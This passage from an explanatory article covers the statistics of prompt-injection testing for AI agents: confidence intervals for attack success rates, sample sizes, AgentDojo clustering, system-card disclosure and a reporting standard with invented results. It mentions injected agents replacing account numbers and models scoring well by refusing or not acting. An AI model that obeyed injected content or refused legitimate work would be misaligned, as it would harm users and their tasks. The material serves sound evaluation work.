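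Shaw uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. With *p* as the measured rate and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For one success in 43, this gives a range of about 0.4% to 12%, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be as low as one in 250 or as high as one in eight. A company might accept the lower rate but not the higher one, so the test has not shown whether the rate is acceptable.

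More runs narrow the interval. If no attack succeeds, its upper limit falls from about 8% for 43 attacks to 0.4% for 949, the number Reflection ran against Kimi K3.

Testers can also work out in advance how many attacks they need. Suppose they want to detect a fall in the ASR from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and let *p̄* be the average of the two. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of attacks needed in each condition is

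[1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Shaw estimates that detecting a fall from 60% to 35% takes 62 attack scenarios per condition, and this formula gives the same number. A test with 43 scenarios could therefore miss even a large improvement. Detecting a smaller fall, from 5% to 2%, takes about 590 attacks per condition, and many current models have rates in that range. The formula assumes two separate sets of attacks. Testers can often use fewer if they run the same attacks against both agents and compare the results for each attack.

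All these calculations treat each run as a fresh piece of evidence, which overstates what most benchmarks provide. In AgentDojo, for example, each attacker's goal appears in many runs. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of runs in each group and *r* is the correlation between runs in the same group. In the newer AgentDojo office, the runs that share a goal form a group of 40. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the office's 560 runs contain about as much information as 114 independent ones. For an ASR of 30%, the margin of error grows from 3.8 points to 8.4. To reduce it, a tester would do better to add new goals than to pair the old ones with more tasks.

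Rankings make the problem worse because they involve so many comparisons. Eleven models form 55 pairs. If all 11 were equally safe, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would be expected to produce about three statistically significant differences. Li, Fung and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons when they test the links between their four benchmarks, but readers of a league table usually have to compare models by eye. In the original AgentDojo results, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's ASR was 28.6 ± 3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet's was 26.7 ± 3.5, so their order means little.

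Sampling error and differences in method both affect a comparison in *CorrGRPO*. Its table lists the original AgentDojo results above those of a small Qwen model trained on AgentDojo cases with the paper's method. The trained model completed 95.2% of clean tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the original ten. But 95.2% is 20 out of 21 tasks, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 99%, and Claude had no such training. *CorrGRPO* notes that the protocols differ.

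### What developers disclose

A system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, often includes a score for prompt injection. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what kind of attacker the testers used, how many attempts the attacker had, which safeguards were on, and how much of the user's work the agent still completed.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report results from Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. A shared outside test makes their models easier to compare, but only if each developer states the round, the number of attempts and the safeguards used. Comparing one model's attack success rate for a single attempt with another's rate within 100 attempts would not reliably show which is safer.

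Reflection's report on Beam describes its tests in enough detail to check each of these points. It gives results from its own harness and from an automated attacker that Gray Swan ran:

| | Reflection's tests | Gray Swan's automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One fixed message, the same for every model | A trained attacker that writes its own injections |
| Attempts | One per scenario, in 949 and 560 scenarios | Up to 200 per scenario |
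| Material | Tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 85 recorded agent runs, replayed from the point of attack |
| Safeguards | Results with and without the written policy | Gray Swan's own harness or OpenClaw |
| User's work | Completion with and without an attack | Not part of the success measure |

Neither test would be enough alone. Reflection's own tests measure utility but use an easy attack. Gray Swan's test uses a stronger attacker but doesn't measure whether the agent then finishes its task. Gray Swan also trained its attacker against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution when comparing results across models.

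Because Reflection reports utility alongside ASR, it can flag a misleading score. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an ASR of only 4.6% on the AgentDyn tasks, but it completed just 21.7% of them when not under attack. Reflection notes under the table that the low ASR is partly due to the model not acting at all.

Reflection reports that Beam lost 0.7 points of utility under attack, completing 87.6% of clean AgentDojo tasks and 86.9% under attack. A change in weighting could explain some or all of that difference, because the clean figure counts each of 97 tasks once, while more than half of the 949 attacked runs are in the office environment. *Render Before Reading* avoids this problem by repeating clean tasks on the same schedule as the attacked ones, with only the injection removed. The policy in Mirror's instructions lowered Beam's clean completion by 1.0 point, which is one task out of 97.

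### A standard for reports

Li, Fung and colleagues propose eight things that every new agent-safety benchmark should report. They wrote the list for people who build benchmarks, but most of it also suits a company testing one agent. Here is how it might look for the purchasing clerk's agent, with invented results:

| Item in the proposed standard | Entry for the clerk's agent |
|---|---|
| Threat model and the agent's authority | An outsider who can write only the attachment; the agent can read files and change supplier records |
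| Realism of the environment | Simulated mailbox, working copy of the database |
| Joint measure of safety and utility | Safe completion in 60 of 100 attacked runs |
| Over-refusal on legitimate tasks | Refused 3 of 50 genuine requests to change an account number |
| Harm weighted by severity | Account number replaced in 4 runs, harmless email sent in 14 |
| Variation between runs, with 95% intervals | Safe completion between 50% and 69% |
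| Check on any model used as a judge | None used; a program compared the records |
| Correlation with general capability tests | Not possible for one agent; it completed 80% of clean tasks |

The last item is useful mainly to benchmark builders. If safety scores rise and fall with general capability across many models, the benchmark may be measuring capability rather than safety. The severity entry gives separate counts, so the tester doesn't have to justify a choice of weights.

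The list has some important gaps for tests under attack. It doesn't cover whether the attacks were static or adaptive, how many attempts the attacker had, or in how many runs the agent saw the attack. It also leaves out the harness, its version and the safeguards in use. Two reports could therefore follow the standard in full and still give different results for the same model, and readers couldn't tell why.

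The trouble with the survey's AgentDojo scores suggests that reports should also state in words what a high score means. Writing "the attacker's goal was achieved in 18 of 100 runs" instead of "security: 0.18" prevents readers from interpreting the result backwards. The published table also gives no utility scores for AgentDojo, so readers can't tell whether the three models at 100% were still finishing their users' tasks.
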